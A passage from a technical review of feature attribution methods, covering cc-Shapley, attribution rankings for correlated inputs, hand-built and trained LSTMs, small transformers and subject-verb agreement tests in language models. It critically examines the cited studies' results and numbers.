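Here diabetes is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest, 15% of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose level of 130, the formula implies a 99% probability of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 20, 21% after 60, and less than 0.1% after 100. A large breakfast explains the high glucose, so diabetes is less likely. A large carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected against diabetes.

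Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Its causes can be independent and still become associated once we know its value. Martin and Haufe avoid this by asking what an input reveals about the target when someone has *set* the other inputs instead of observing them. For an input $x_j$ and a set $S$ of other inputs, its importance is

$$I_{do(S)}(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(S)]$$

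where $do(S)$ means that someone sets the inputs in $S$ to their values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value, averages this over all sets $S$ with the usual Shapley weights.

If $x_2$ in the two-sensor example is the noise that enters $x_1$, then $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$. If someone sets $x_1$ to 2, that value no longer reflects $z$, so $x_2$ still carries no information about $z$ and its score is 0. The expected value of $z$ is 0.46 if we know only that $x_1 = 2$, and −1 if someone has also set $x_2$ to 3, so the score of $x_1$ is the average, −0.27. The benefit of cancelling the noise now counts toward $x_1$, the input that contains the signal.

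When $y$ is the product of two inputs, the inputs still get nonzero scores, because $x_1$ determines $y$ once someone has set $x_2$. cc-Shapley therefore violates the statistical association property in this case. Martin and Haufe prove the property only for data in which every independence follows from the causal graph, which isn't true of the product. This exception is useful for detecting interactions.

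Earlier causal versions of Shapley values handle the breakfast example less well. Two of them give both inputs a score of zero, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. The causal Shapley values from the first section apply interventions to the model instead of the target and still give carbohydrates a negative score.

Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on simulated patients for whom a higher body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high index a negative score, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley moved the scores of two proteins closer to their marginal associations with the target. One would expect this shift if colliders had distorted the ordinary scores, but nobody knows the correct scores for those data.

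The method requires the causal graph and assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. It also requires fitting two models for every input and every set of other inputs, so the computation quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. The scores no longer add up to the output, as the total of −0.27 in the sensor example shows.

A nonzero cc-Shapley value doesn't identify a cause either. Glucose has a nonzero value although it is an effect of diabetes. In the chain from the first section, $x_1$ influences $y$ only through $x_2$, yet both features get a value of 1.5 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The definition uses the target instead of a particular network's output, so the scores describe the data and can't show what a given network relies on.

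### Correlated inputs and opposite rankings

In the same chain, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are so strongly correlated that a network computing $3x_1$ and another computing $3x_2$ predict $y$ almost equally well. Correct scores rank $x_1$ highest for the first network and $x_2$ highest for the second.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), turns this into a theorem about rankings. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $x_j$ above $x_k$ whenever the model's score for $x_j$ is higher, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. (Completeness here is unrelated to whether scores add up to the output.) If two models order some pair of inputs in opposite ways, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs above the other,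 and stability requires the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the models disagree and defines stability as having one ranking for all of them. By the same reasoning, no single number can be the weight of $x_1$ in two networks that give it different weights. The theorem doesn't show that any score is wrong about the network it describes.

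Caraker and colleagues claim that models will inevitably disagree about how to rank any positively correlated inputs in a group, as long as the training procedure treats the inputs alike. This is true only if the inputs are also interchangeable in the data. In the chain, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.995, but $x_2$ predicts $y$ better. With 100 observations, the ranking can easily differ between samples. With a million, the standard error of $x_1$'s weight in a linear regression is only about 0.01, and $x_2$ ranks first practically every time. Caraker and colleagues also acknowledge that part of their argument for inevitability is informal.

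Their survey shows that disagreement is common in practice, at least for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 such models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more, which have more pairs that could change order. In a separate experiment on breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nucleus size that had a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time.

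The theory is less successful at predicting how unequal the scores should be. For two inputs with correlation $\rho$, it predicts that one boosted-tree model will score its preferred input higher by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26. Caraker and colleagues measured how often the trees used each input, which their theory treats as proportional to the scores, and found ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. At a correlation of 0.3, the predicted ratio is 1.10, but the deepest trees had a ratio of 2.23. An adjusted formula with a fitted constant is more accurate for the shallowest trees.

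### What the machine-checked proof establishes

Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This makes a logical error in the verified results very unlikely. Lean also exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions.

Lean checks only that conclusions follow from assumptions. The main theorem assumes that models disagree, so the proof doesn't show that any particular set of trained models does. The factor $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ follows from axioms that specify how often boosted trees use each input, and the proof essentially divides one assumed count by another. Caraker and colleagues also verified that their main axioms don't contradict each other, but consistent axioms can still be false, and the measured ratios suggest that these are poor approximations for real trees. Lean also can't check whether "stable" is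 a sensible name for a ranking that doesn't depend on which model it describes.

It also doesn't check what a paper reports about other work. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about what users can't infer from methods that are complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues misreport it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, though integrated gradients has both.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the absolute SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be told apart. The average shows which inputs models of this kind tend to use on these data. For someone who wants to learn about the data, a tie is less misleading than an order that depends on the random seed. But someone who has to explain a decision by one model still needs that model's own scores, even if another training run would have reversed their order.

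## Sequence networks whose dependencies are known

If we know how a network arrives at its output, we can check attribution scores directly against that knowledge. Nobody knows this for a large trained network, but researchers can know it for a small one by setting the weights by hand or by training the network on a task that leaves few ways to succeed. Hao set the weights by hand in four LSTMs that solve their tasks perfectly.

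### Three tasks and four hand-built LSTMs

| Task | What the network decides | Example | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Does the string have more a's than b's? | *aaab*: yes | About the same size for every letter, with opposite signs for a and b |
| Subsequences | Does it contain *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, possibly with other letters in between? | *acb*: yes | Nonzero only for letters that belong to such a subsequence |
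| Brackets | Which closing bracket does the string need next? | *( [* : a square one | Largest for the last unclosed bracket |

The counting network has a single memory cell, and its gates stay at almost exactly 1. It adds 0.46 to the memory for each a and subtracts 0.46 for each b. The score for "yes" is the tanh of the memory, and the score for "no" is a small constant.

One network for the subsequence task uses seven memory cells as counters. Four count how often each letter has appeared, and three count the *b*'s, *c*'s and *d*'s that complete a subsequence. The network adds a *b* to the fifth counter only if an earlier *a* has opened that counter's input gate.

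A second network solves the same task by imitating a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state with each letter. The network has one memory cell for every pair of state and letter, and it erases all of the cells at each step. The previous state affects the next one only through the input gate, which controls which cell the new letter can switch on.

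The bracket network keeps a list of unclosed brackets, called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the latest one whenever a bracket closes. Round brackets are stored as 1 and square brackets as −1. After a removal, the network multiplies the remaining entries, from oldest to newest, by increasing powers of two and adds them up. The latest unclosed bracket outweighs all the others combined, so it determines the sign of the sum.

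### The same answers with different scores

Hao tested occlusion, saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. On the counting task, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the expected scores. Occlusion got the signs right but not the sizes. For *aaabb*, its scores work out to 0.43 for each a and −0.30 for each b, because tanh flattens as the memory moves away from zero.

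Saliency gave every letter a score of zero because Hao added up the gradients without taking their absolute values. Each letter is a vector with two entries, and the gradients for the two entries are equal and opposite, so they cancel. With absolute values, every letter would get the same positive score, which still wouldn't distinguish a's from b's.

On the subsequence task, the string *aacb* counts as "yes" because of its two a's and its b. For the network with counters, LRP highlighted only the b, because an a acts only by opening a gate and Hao used the rule that gives gates no relevance. Occlusion and gradient times input also gave the a's zero, because one a is enough and removing the other changes nothing. Integrated gradients gave nonzero scores to both a's and the b.

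The automaton network gives the same answers, but its scores looked different. Saliency, gradient times input and LRP highlighted only the last letter, and integrated gradients gave erratic scores. Occlusion replaces a letter with zeros, which resets this network to its starting state and erases the effect of all earlier letters. Occluding the c in *aacb* therefore also erases both a's, so the irrelevant c gets a high score.

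On the bracket task, LRP always highlighted the correct bracket if there was one. It gave earlier unclosed brackets progressively smaller scores, which matches the powers of two inside the network. Occlusion found the correct bracket only some of the time, and the three gradient-based methods gave zeros everywhere.

Hao also ran a removal test on 100 random strings that contained a subsequence. The test repeatedly removes the letter with the highest score and recalculates the scores until no subsequence is left. The table shows the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

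| Method | Network with counters | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| Saliency | 98% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| LRP | 64% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible order | 43% | 43% |

Every shortened string is still a valid input, so the usual objection about off-distribution inputs doesn't apply. Occlusion did by far the best on the automaton network, even though it highlights irrelevant letters. The other four methods were at best barely better than a random order.

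### What saturation does to the scores

A gate is saturated when its value is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to its input have almost no effect. Gates use the sigmoid function, whose slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but less than one millionth at 14. In the automaton network, earlier letters can affect the output only through saturated gates, so their gradients are almost zero even though changing one of these letters can change the answer.

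Saturation can set in abruptly. The network with counters has a setting $u$ that controls how much each letter adds to the memory. For the string *accb*, Hao's weights with $u = 0.7$ imply gradient-times-input scores of 0.24 for a and 0.31 for b. With $u = 0.8$, the score of a drops to 0.004, while that of b is 0.30 and the output rises only from 0.53 to 0.58.

Hao also compared networks with $u = 8$, 16 and 64. The amounts they add to the memory differ by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for them. Hao concludes that the idea behind implementation invariance doesn't hold in practice.

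This conclusion is too strong for integrated gradients. The gates in this network don't read the letters directly, so $u$ only multiplies the input, and the output can be written as $\Phi(ux)$ with the same function $\Phi$ for every $u$. With a baseline of zero, the score of entry $i$ is then

$$a_i = x_i \int_0^u \frac{\partial \Phi(sx)}{\partial x_i} \, ds$$

where the derivative is that of $\Phi$ at the point $sx$. Beyond $s = 8$ it is practically zero, so the exact scores are the same for all three networks, at about 0.5 for a and 0.27 for b. The differences must come from approximating the integral. With $u = 64$, almost all of the change happens in the first 5% of the line from the baseline to the input. If one used 50 evenly spaced points, a would score 0 and b would score 0.19, although the output is 0.76. Comparing the sum of the scores with the output, as Sundararajan and colleagues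 recommend, would reveal the error.

The zeros on the bracket task can't be exact for integrated gradients either. When the network predicts a round bracket, its score for that bracket is 0.76, compared with 0 for an all-zero input, so the exact attribution scores would have to add up to the difference, 0.76.

LRP has a different numerical problem. In *aabbb*, the first four letters cancel and leave the counting network's memory at zero. LRP assigns relevance to a memory in proportion to its content, so an empty memory passes none back to the earlier letters, and the last b gets all of it. If the memory instead holds a tiny amount $\delta$, it receives a tiny relevance, which LRP then divides by $\delta + \epsilon$. The tiny relevance and the tiny divisor nearly cancel as long as $\delta$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, which Hao set to 0.001. Otherwise $\epsilon$ absorbs almost all the relevance.

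Making the gates less extreme leaves a small remainder in the memory and so reduces the problem. Hao tested this on 1,000 strings in which some opening part had equal numbers of a's and b's:

| Input to the gates | Remainder in the memory | Accuracy | Strings with blank LRP scores for such a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.0005 | 100% | 22.0% |
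| 10 | 0.00002 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 0.000003 | 100% | 99.8% |

The original network uses an input of 50, far more than it needs to solve the task. Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, because it relies on gradients and makes hardly any progress on a gate whose gradient has vanished. The counting is more realistic, since Hao cites evidence that LSTMs learn on their own to use memory cells as counters. LRP also ignores letters that act only through gates, and occlusion misses redundant letters, and these two failures don't depend on extreme weights.

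### Arithmetic with trained LSTMs

Researchers who control the data can also know which features deserve credit in a trained network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets for this purpose in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (excerpts that a model selects as the basis for its answer).

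*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task with an even clearer answer. An LSTM reads a sequence of random numbers, two of which are in a separate input channel. It has to add these two, or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest. A single memory cell is enough, so the whole network has 17 weights. The researchers trained 50 networks for addition and 50 for subtraction on sequences of up to 10 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error was below 0.0001.

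The right scores are the two numbers themselves, with a minus sign for the second one in subtraction. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, LRP with no relevance for gates, and contextual decomposition all had correlations above 0.999 with the two numbers. Contextual decomposition is a method for LSTMs that splits the network's state into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else. Subtraction was much harder:

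| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with the first number | Correlation with the second number | Share of all scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP, nothing for gates | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
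| LRP, proportional split | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Addition needs only a running total, but subtraction requires the network to keep track of which number came first, so it has to use its gates. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the training data included no sequences with only one relevant number. They attribute the failure of contextual decomposition to saturated gates, which the method approximates poorly.

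Occlusion still measures a real change in the output. If blanking out an irrelevant number changes the result, the network's output does depend on that position for unusual inputs like this. The task determines only what a good network does with normal inputs.

AttnLRP later used the equal split for attention. In an LSTM, this split gives half of the memory's relevance to the forget gate at every step, so less than 0.1% of the relevance remains in the memory after 10 steps back. The proportional split divides relevance between the gate and the signal in proportion to the sizes of their inputs. Its share of 15% is what spreading the scores evenly over 13 or 14 positions would give.

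This test can't expose the main weakness of giving gates no relevance, because the same input both triggers storage and contains the number to be stored. The right token therefore receives relevance even if the rule ignores the gate. In Hao's subsequence task, the trigger and the stored content are separate letters, so the rule misses the letter a.

How much this matters depends on how a trained network handles words such as "not". Arras and colleagues examined an LSTM that rates film reviews, using 213 phrases in which negating a positive word led to a negative prediction. Under the same LRP rule, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. This network evidently doesn't handle negation through gates alone, since the negation would then have received no relevance.

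They also removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. The results were scaled so that a random order scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. On sentences that the network had classified correctly, LRP with no relevance for gates scored 97, gradient times input 66, and the equal split −3. Occlusion is the reference because it measures almost the same thing as the test. But occlusion failed on subtraction, so a method that does well on this test may still give the wrong scores when the order of the inputs matters.

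### Forgotten inputs and missed inputs

Distance adds a problem of its own. Take a memory that loses a tenth of its content at each step:

$$c_t = 0.9 \, c_{t-1} + x_t$$

A state space model can have a single number as its memory, which it multiplies by 0.9 at each step before adding the new input. If the model outputs that number, the gradient for an input 50 steps back is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. This low score is correct, since raising that input by 1 raises the output by only about 0.005.

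Now compare a memory that works like a switch:

$$h_t = \tanh(4 h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

If the first input is 1 and all later ones are 0, the memory rises to 0.999 and stays there. If the first input is −1, the memory settles at −0.999. The output depends completely on the first input, however long ago it was. But the memory is saturated, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.005, and after 50 steps the gradient is practically zero. A gradient can therefore nearly vanish both for an input that the model has forgotten and for one that determines its output. Occlusion distinguishes these cases, because replacing the first input with zero changes the output by 0.999.

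Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradients in LSTMs fade with distance because of the forget gate. Their formula overstates the loss because it multiplies the gradient at every step by the output gate and the slope of tanh, as well as by the forget gate. The cell state passes directly from one step to the next, so on this path the output gate and the slope of tanh apply only once, at the end. If the forget gate is exactly 1, the gradient along the direct path doesn't shrink over any distance.

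LRP relevance can fade in the same way. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, show for a simplified LSTM that an input's relevance is proportional to the product of all later forget gates. They propose LSTMs without forget gates, in which new inputs supply memory content but don't control any gates. In such a network, relevance doesn't fade with distance, and there is no gating by the input for LRP to ignore. However, this changes the network to suit the method, so it doesn't help explain an already trained LSTM.

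To measure the fading, Ismail and colleagues created sequences of 100 steps with 100 measurements each. The data were random noise except for a block of informative measurements, to which they added 1 in one class and from which they subtracted 1 in the other. They compared the saliency scores $a_i$ with the input by calculating

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, a_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, a_i)}$$

| Position of the informative block | Accuracy of the LSTM | Overlap of saliency with the input |
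|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 |

With the early block, the LSTM was hardly better than guessing between the two classes. It hadn't learned to use the block, so the missing scores aren't an error of the method. With the middle block, its accuracy was 98.6%. It must have used the block, because the rest of the input was noise, but the scores didn't show this. They also failed to show the use of the early block by an LSTM whose output used the maximum of each hidden unit over all steps. Its accuracy was 99.9%, but the overlap was only 0.002.

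The overlap measure is crude. It depends on the overall size of the scores as well as their location. If every score were one hundredth of the corresponding input, the overlap would be 0.01. The noise also counts in the denominator, so the overlap can't reach 1 when the scores highlight only the block.

A test on brain scans provides better evidence that LSTMs use inputs that their saliency scores miss. People were scanned while they performed a task and then rested, and the LSTM had to identify the task. A network trained only on the rest periods did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of the LSTM's inputs came from the rest period.

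Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Ismail and colleagues then took the top inputs of a second network, whose memory cells attend to all earlier inputs instead of just the current one. Removing these inputs from the LSTM's data lowered its accuracy by 6%. The LSTM therefore relied more on the second network's top inputs than on its own.

The second network gives every input a short path to the output. Its overlap was between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions of the block. But its accuracy fell to 77.6% when the block's position varied between sequences, while an LSTM with more conventional attention reached 100%. This remedy again requires a new network, so it can't show what the old one relied on.

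### The right moment but the wrong measurement

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to 70 synthetic datasets. They tested ten attribution methods on LSTMs, LSTMs with the modified memory cells, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along a sequence. They reported results only for networks with above 95% accuracy, which largely rules out forgetting as an explanation for bad scores.

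Because the researchers generated the data, they could replace high-scoring measurements with new samples of the original noise. This avoids the gaps and zeros that make ordinary removal tests hard to interpret. They also calculated precision, the share of high-scoring measurements that were informative, and recall, the share of informative measurements that got high scores.

The methods often identified the right moment but not the right measurement. If one measurement at a time step had a high score, almost all the others at that step did too. For example, a method might find the hour when a patient's condition changed but give high scores to heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, even if only heart rate had changed. The network's architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For LSTMs, removing the top-scoring measurements wasn't clearly more damaging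 than removing random ones.

Redundancy in the data may explain some of the low recall. In the standard versions of two designs, more than 35% of all measurements were informative, and a network can classify such data without using all of them. A faithful score would then leave out some informative measurements. Redundancy doesn't explain the low precision, because the uninformative measurements were pure noise.

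The same methods gave fairly accurate scores when a convolutional network treated the whole series as an image and when the researchers rearranged the series into one long sequence of measurements. The researchers conclude that the inaccuracy arises when time and measurements are separate dimensions, but they do not establish the exact mechanism.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores moments and measurements separately. It masks one step $t$, recalculates the scores $R$ for the whole series, and adds up how much they have changed. It then does the same for each measurement $i$ and multiplies the results:

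$$\Delta_t = \sum \bigl| R(X) - R(X \text{ without step } t) \bigr|, \qquad \Delta_i = \sum \bigl| R(X) - R(X \text{ without measurement } i) \bigr|$$

$$R^{\text{rescaled}}_{i,t} = \Delta_i \, \Delta_t$$

To save time, the method skips the second calculation for steps whose $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold. On temporal convolutional networks, rescaling plain gradients raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. SmoothGrad didn't benefit, probably because its added noise also changes the scores between runs.

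The product can't show that different measurements matter at different moments. In the algorithm's formula, masking a measurement removes it from the entire series, so $\Delta_i$ is the same at every moment. Suppose a forecast depends on the temperature at noon and the rainfall at midnight, and all four values of $\Delta$ are 1. The rescaled scores would then be just as high for the temperature at midnight and the rainfall at noon. These two datasets can't reveal this limitation because in both, the same measurements matter at every relevant moment, and a product can describe that pattern.

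Rescaling also takes a lot of computation. For 50 steps and 50 measurements, the algorithm recalculates all the scores up to 2,550 times. It can still miss an input that the original method ignores, because it measures changes in the scores instead of the output.

### Transformers that reverse and sort

For transformers, distance matters less because a position can read an early token directly. Redundancy remains a problem, as a test of transformer components shows. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven integers, then tested them on longer ones. Each transformer has four layers, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer, for a total of 20 components.

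Ye scored the network's components rather than its inputs. Each component's score is the size of the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye compared this score with the measured loss of accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average.

On reversal, the rank correlation between gradient scores and measured effects averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. On sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs, ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave similar results, 0.73 and 0.34, so the kind of replacement doesn't explain the gap between reversal and sorting.

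Ye explains the gap by redundancy. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and the rest of the network subtracts 2, which leaves a lead of 4. Removing one head reduces the lead to 1, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both reduces it to −2, and the answer is wrong. Each head has a substantial gradient because the lead responds to it, but removing one head at a time suggests that neither is needed.

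The sorting networks behaved like this. Ye looked at components, mostly in the early layers, that ranked much higher by gradient than by measured effect. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one run, removing them individually raised accuracy by half a point, but removing them together lowered it by 73 points.

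Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what would be expected from the individual results, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss for a single component. If the effects were additive, removing two components would lose 6.2 points and removing three would lose 9.3, so the joint loss is still about 7 or 5 times the sum of the separate losses, respectively.

This result also weakens the case against the gradients. Ye judged each component's importance by removing it alone, and by that standard the early components have little importance and the gradients overrate them. But when Ye removed the two components that seemed most overrated from the sorting networks, performance fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two that seemed most underrated. Removing one component at a time was therefore a poor guide to what the network needed on this task, so part of the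 low correlation comes from Ye's standard.

On reversal, the underrated components did matter more, with a loss of 36.4 points compared with 10.1. Redundancy can't explain why a component with a small gradient has a large effect, but saturation could, as in the memory that works like a switch. Differences in gradient size between layers are another likely factor. In the sorting networks, the average size fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so a ranking across layers partly reflects depth.

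Transformers also have a counterpart to Hao's hand-built LSTMs. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that builds transformers from programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. The compiled network's mechanism is therefore known in advance, and the paper proposes testing gradient-based attribution on such networks.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections with 121 and 86 known programs. It also notes that transformers compiled with *Tracr* use only hard attention, in which a position either attends to another or ignores it completely. Gradients would therefore miss a token that only determines where the network attends, just as they miss letters behind a saturated gate. Some newer networks avoid such artificial weights. The 86 programs come with supposedly more realistic transformers,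 and another method translates compiled networks into ones whose weights have the same distribution as trained weights.

Trained transformers may not work like these programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the computations of small trained transformers as RASP programs, then uses interventions to find a small part of each program that is sufficient. This often recovered a simple program from networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training. Attribution scores for trained weights could be tested against such a program. However, a sufficient program can leave out redundant parts. If either of two heads were enough to produce the answer, the program could contain just one of them, and a faithful score for the other would be wrongly marked as a mistake.

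## Grammatical and long-context dependencies in language models

There is no known program against which to check attribution scores for a large language model, but grammar rules partly determine which words should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet", the plural subject "keys" determines the form of the verb, and "cabinet" is a distraction. A model that reliably chooses the right verb form in such sentences must get the plural from somewhere, and researchers have used attribution scores to test whether it comes from "keys". Scores for long prompts are harder to check because it is rarely known which parts of the prompt should matter.

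### Explaining the difference between two logits

As the first section explained, whatever raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally cancels in their difference. Suppose a model gives "are" a logit of 11 and "is" a logit of 8, with these contributions:

| Words | Contribution to "are" | Contribution to "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| cabinet | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The, to, the | 2 | 3 | −1 |
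| Total | 11 | 8 | 3 |

In "The keys to the cabinet are", an explanation of "are" alone gives "cabinet" almost as much credit as "keys", because a completed noun phrase makes any verb likely. Explaining the difference between the logits for "are" and "is" leaves only the preference for the plural, and "cabinet" gets no credit. Yin and Neubig described this kind of contrastive explanation for language models in 2022. It works with existing attribution methods. With gradient times input, integrated gradients or LRP, the scores for the difference are the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other.

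### Does an LSTM find the subject?

Hao used LRP to explain this difference in an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia. The test sentences came from templates by Marvin and Linzen, which vary the material around the subject. For each sentence, Hao checked whether the subject noun had the largest absolute relevance of all the slots in the template. In the table, italics mark the subject, and the last column shows how often a slot chosen at random would be the subject.

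| Example | Correct verb | Top score on subject | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *senators* laugh | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| The manager the *skater* admires | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| The manager that the *skater* admires | 90% | 54% | 20% |
| The mechanic said the *manager* laughs | 96% | 55% | 20% |
| The *surgeon* in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% | 20% |
| The *customer* that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% | 17% |
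| The *officers* the parents hate laugh | 57% | 20% | 20% |
| The *officers* that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% | 17% |
| The *farmers* smile and swim | 99% | 25% | 25% |
| The *senator* knows many different foreign languages and is | 81% | 23% | 20% |

Across the ten rows, the two percentages have a correlation of 0.65. In the seven templates with a separate slot for a second noun, the model also did worse where that noun had the top score more often (a correlation of −0.65). Hao concludes that the model matches verbs with their subjects and that its successes are not due to accidental correlations. The exception is the sentences about the officers, where accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. There the other noun and its verb ("parents" and "hate") get high scores, and Hao accepts that the model relies on the wrong noun.

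The sentence about the farmers is a different kind of exception. The model almost always gets the verb right, but the subject gets the top score no more often than a random slot would. The words "smile" and "and" get high scores instead. Since coordinated verbs usually share a subject, the model can usually get the second verb right by copying the number of the first, without finding the subject.

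The scores also helped to show that contrasting two verb forms isolates number only if the forms are otherwise interchangeable. Of "like" and "likes", only "like" can also be a preposition, as in "like a brother". In sentences such as the one about the skater, the model sometimes chose "like" where "likes" was correct but never the reverse. Excluding sentences with either form raised accuracy from 85% to 93% in the version without "that", and from 81% to 95% in the long coordinated sentences.

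"The" often scored about as high as the noun beside it, which is harder to explain because "the" has the same form in the singular and the plural. The scores of an article and its noun tended to have opposite signs, and adding them reduced the noun's score to roughly 30%. Hao suggests that articles adjust how much weight the network gives to a noun. But LRP can also produce large, opposite shares when contributions nearly cancel, so the method may cause part of the pattern.

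### What the correlation shows

The correlation is imprecise because it covers only ten templates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.91, and the correlation drops to about 0.37 without the two rows about the officers. The templates also differ in length, number of nouns and whether an earlier verb reveals the answer. A difficult construction could lower both percentages even if the model never used the subject in the way the scores suggest.

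Comparisons within a template avoid this problem. In most templates, the subject outscored the other noun when the model chose the right verb, and the two scores were closer when it chose the wrong one. But part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because the relevances add up to the logit difference, apart from the share that goes to biases. When the wrong verb wins, the relevance against the right verb must therefore exceed the relevance in its favour, and the other noun is an obvious candidate to receive this negative relevance.

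The accuracies rule out some shortcuts even without attribution. The subject is the noun farther from the verb in the sentence about the surgeon and the nearer one in the sentence about the mechanic. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun, or always to the first, would fail on one of these templates whenever the two nouns differed in number.

Another shortcut does seem to help. Hao capitalised the first word of every sentence, which Marvin and Linzen had left in lower case. This raised accuracy from 65% to 84% on sentences like the one about the surgeon, and from 68% to 87% on those like the one about the customer. Hao's explanation is that "The" almost always starts a sentence, so the capital letter is a clue to which noun is likely to be the subject. If so, part of the model's success rests on a regularity of written English unrelated to sentence structure, and the conclusion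 about accidental correlations is too strong.

Hao never changed the subject to see what happened to the verb. Doing so would measure functional dependence directly, and four versions of a sentence are enough. Suppose a model gives these values of $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$:

| | cabinet | cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| key | −2 | −1 |
| keys | 3 | 4 |

Changing the subject's number shifts the difference by 5, while changing the other noun's number shifts it by only 1. The model always chooses the right verb. All four versions are ordinary English, so the test avoids the usual problem of off-distribution inputs. LRP can't replace this test because the relevance it assigns to "keys" covers everything about the word, not only its number.

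The same idea can separate two cues that normally agree, the noun and an earlier verb. After the ungrammatical prompt "The farmer smile and", the next verb would show whether the model matches it to the noun or to the earlier verb. Attribution scores help by suggesting what to change, since few people would otherwise think of testing "and".

### Five methods on three families of models

In 2025, Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to evaluate attribution methods. They started with almost 30,000 Wikipedia sentences from work by Linzen and colleagues and by Goldberg. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all opposite in number to the subject. A grammar parser identified the subject, and about 28,500 sentences remained for each model after filtering.

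The models were two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. BERT predicts missing words, so its input was the whole sentence with the verb masked. The input to GPT-2 and Llama was only the words before the verb. All six models predicted the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of cases, and the researchers scored the attribution methods only on these correct predictions.

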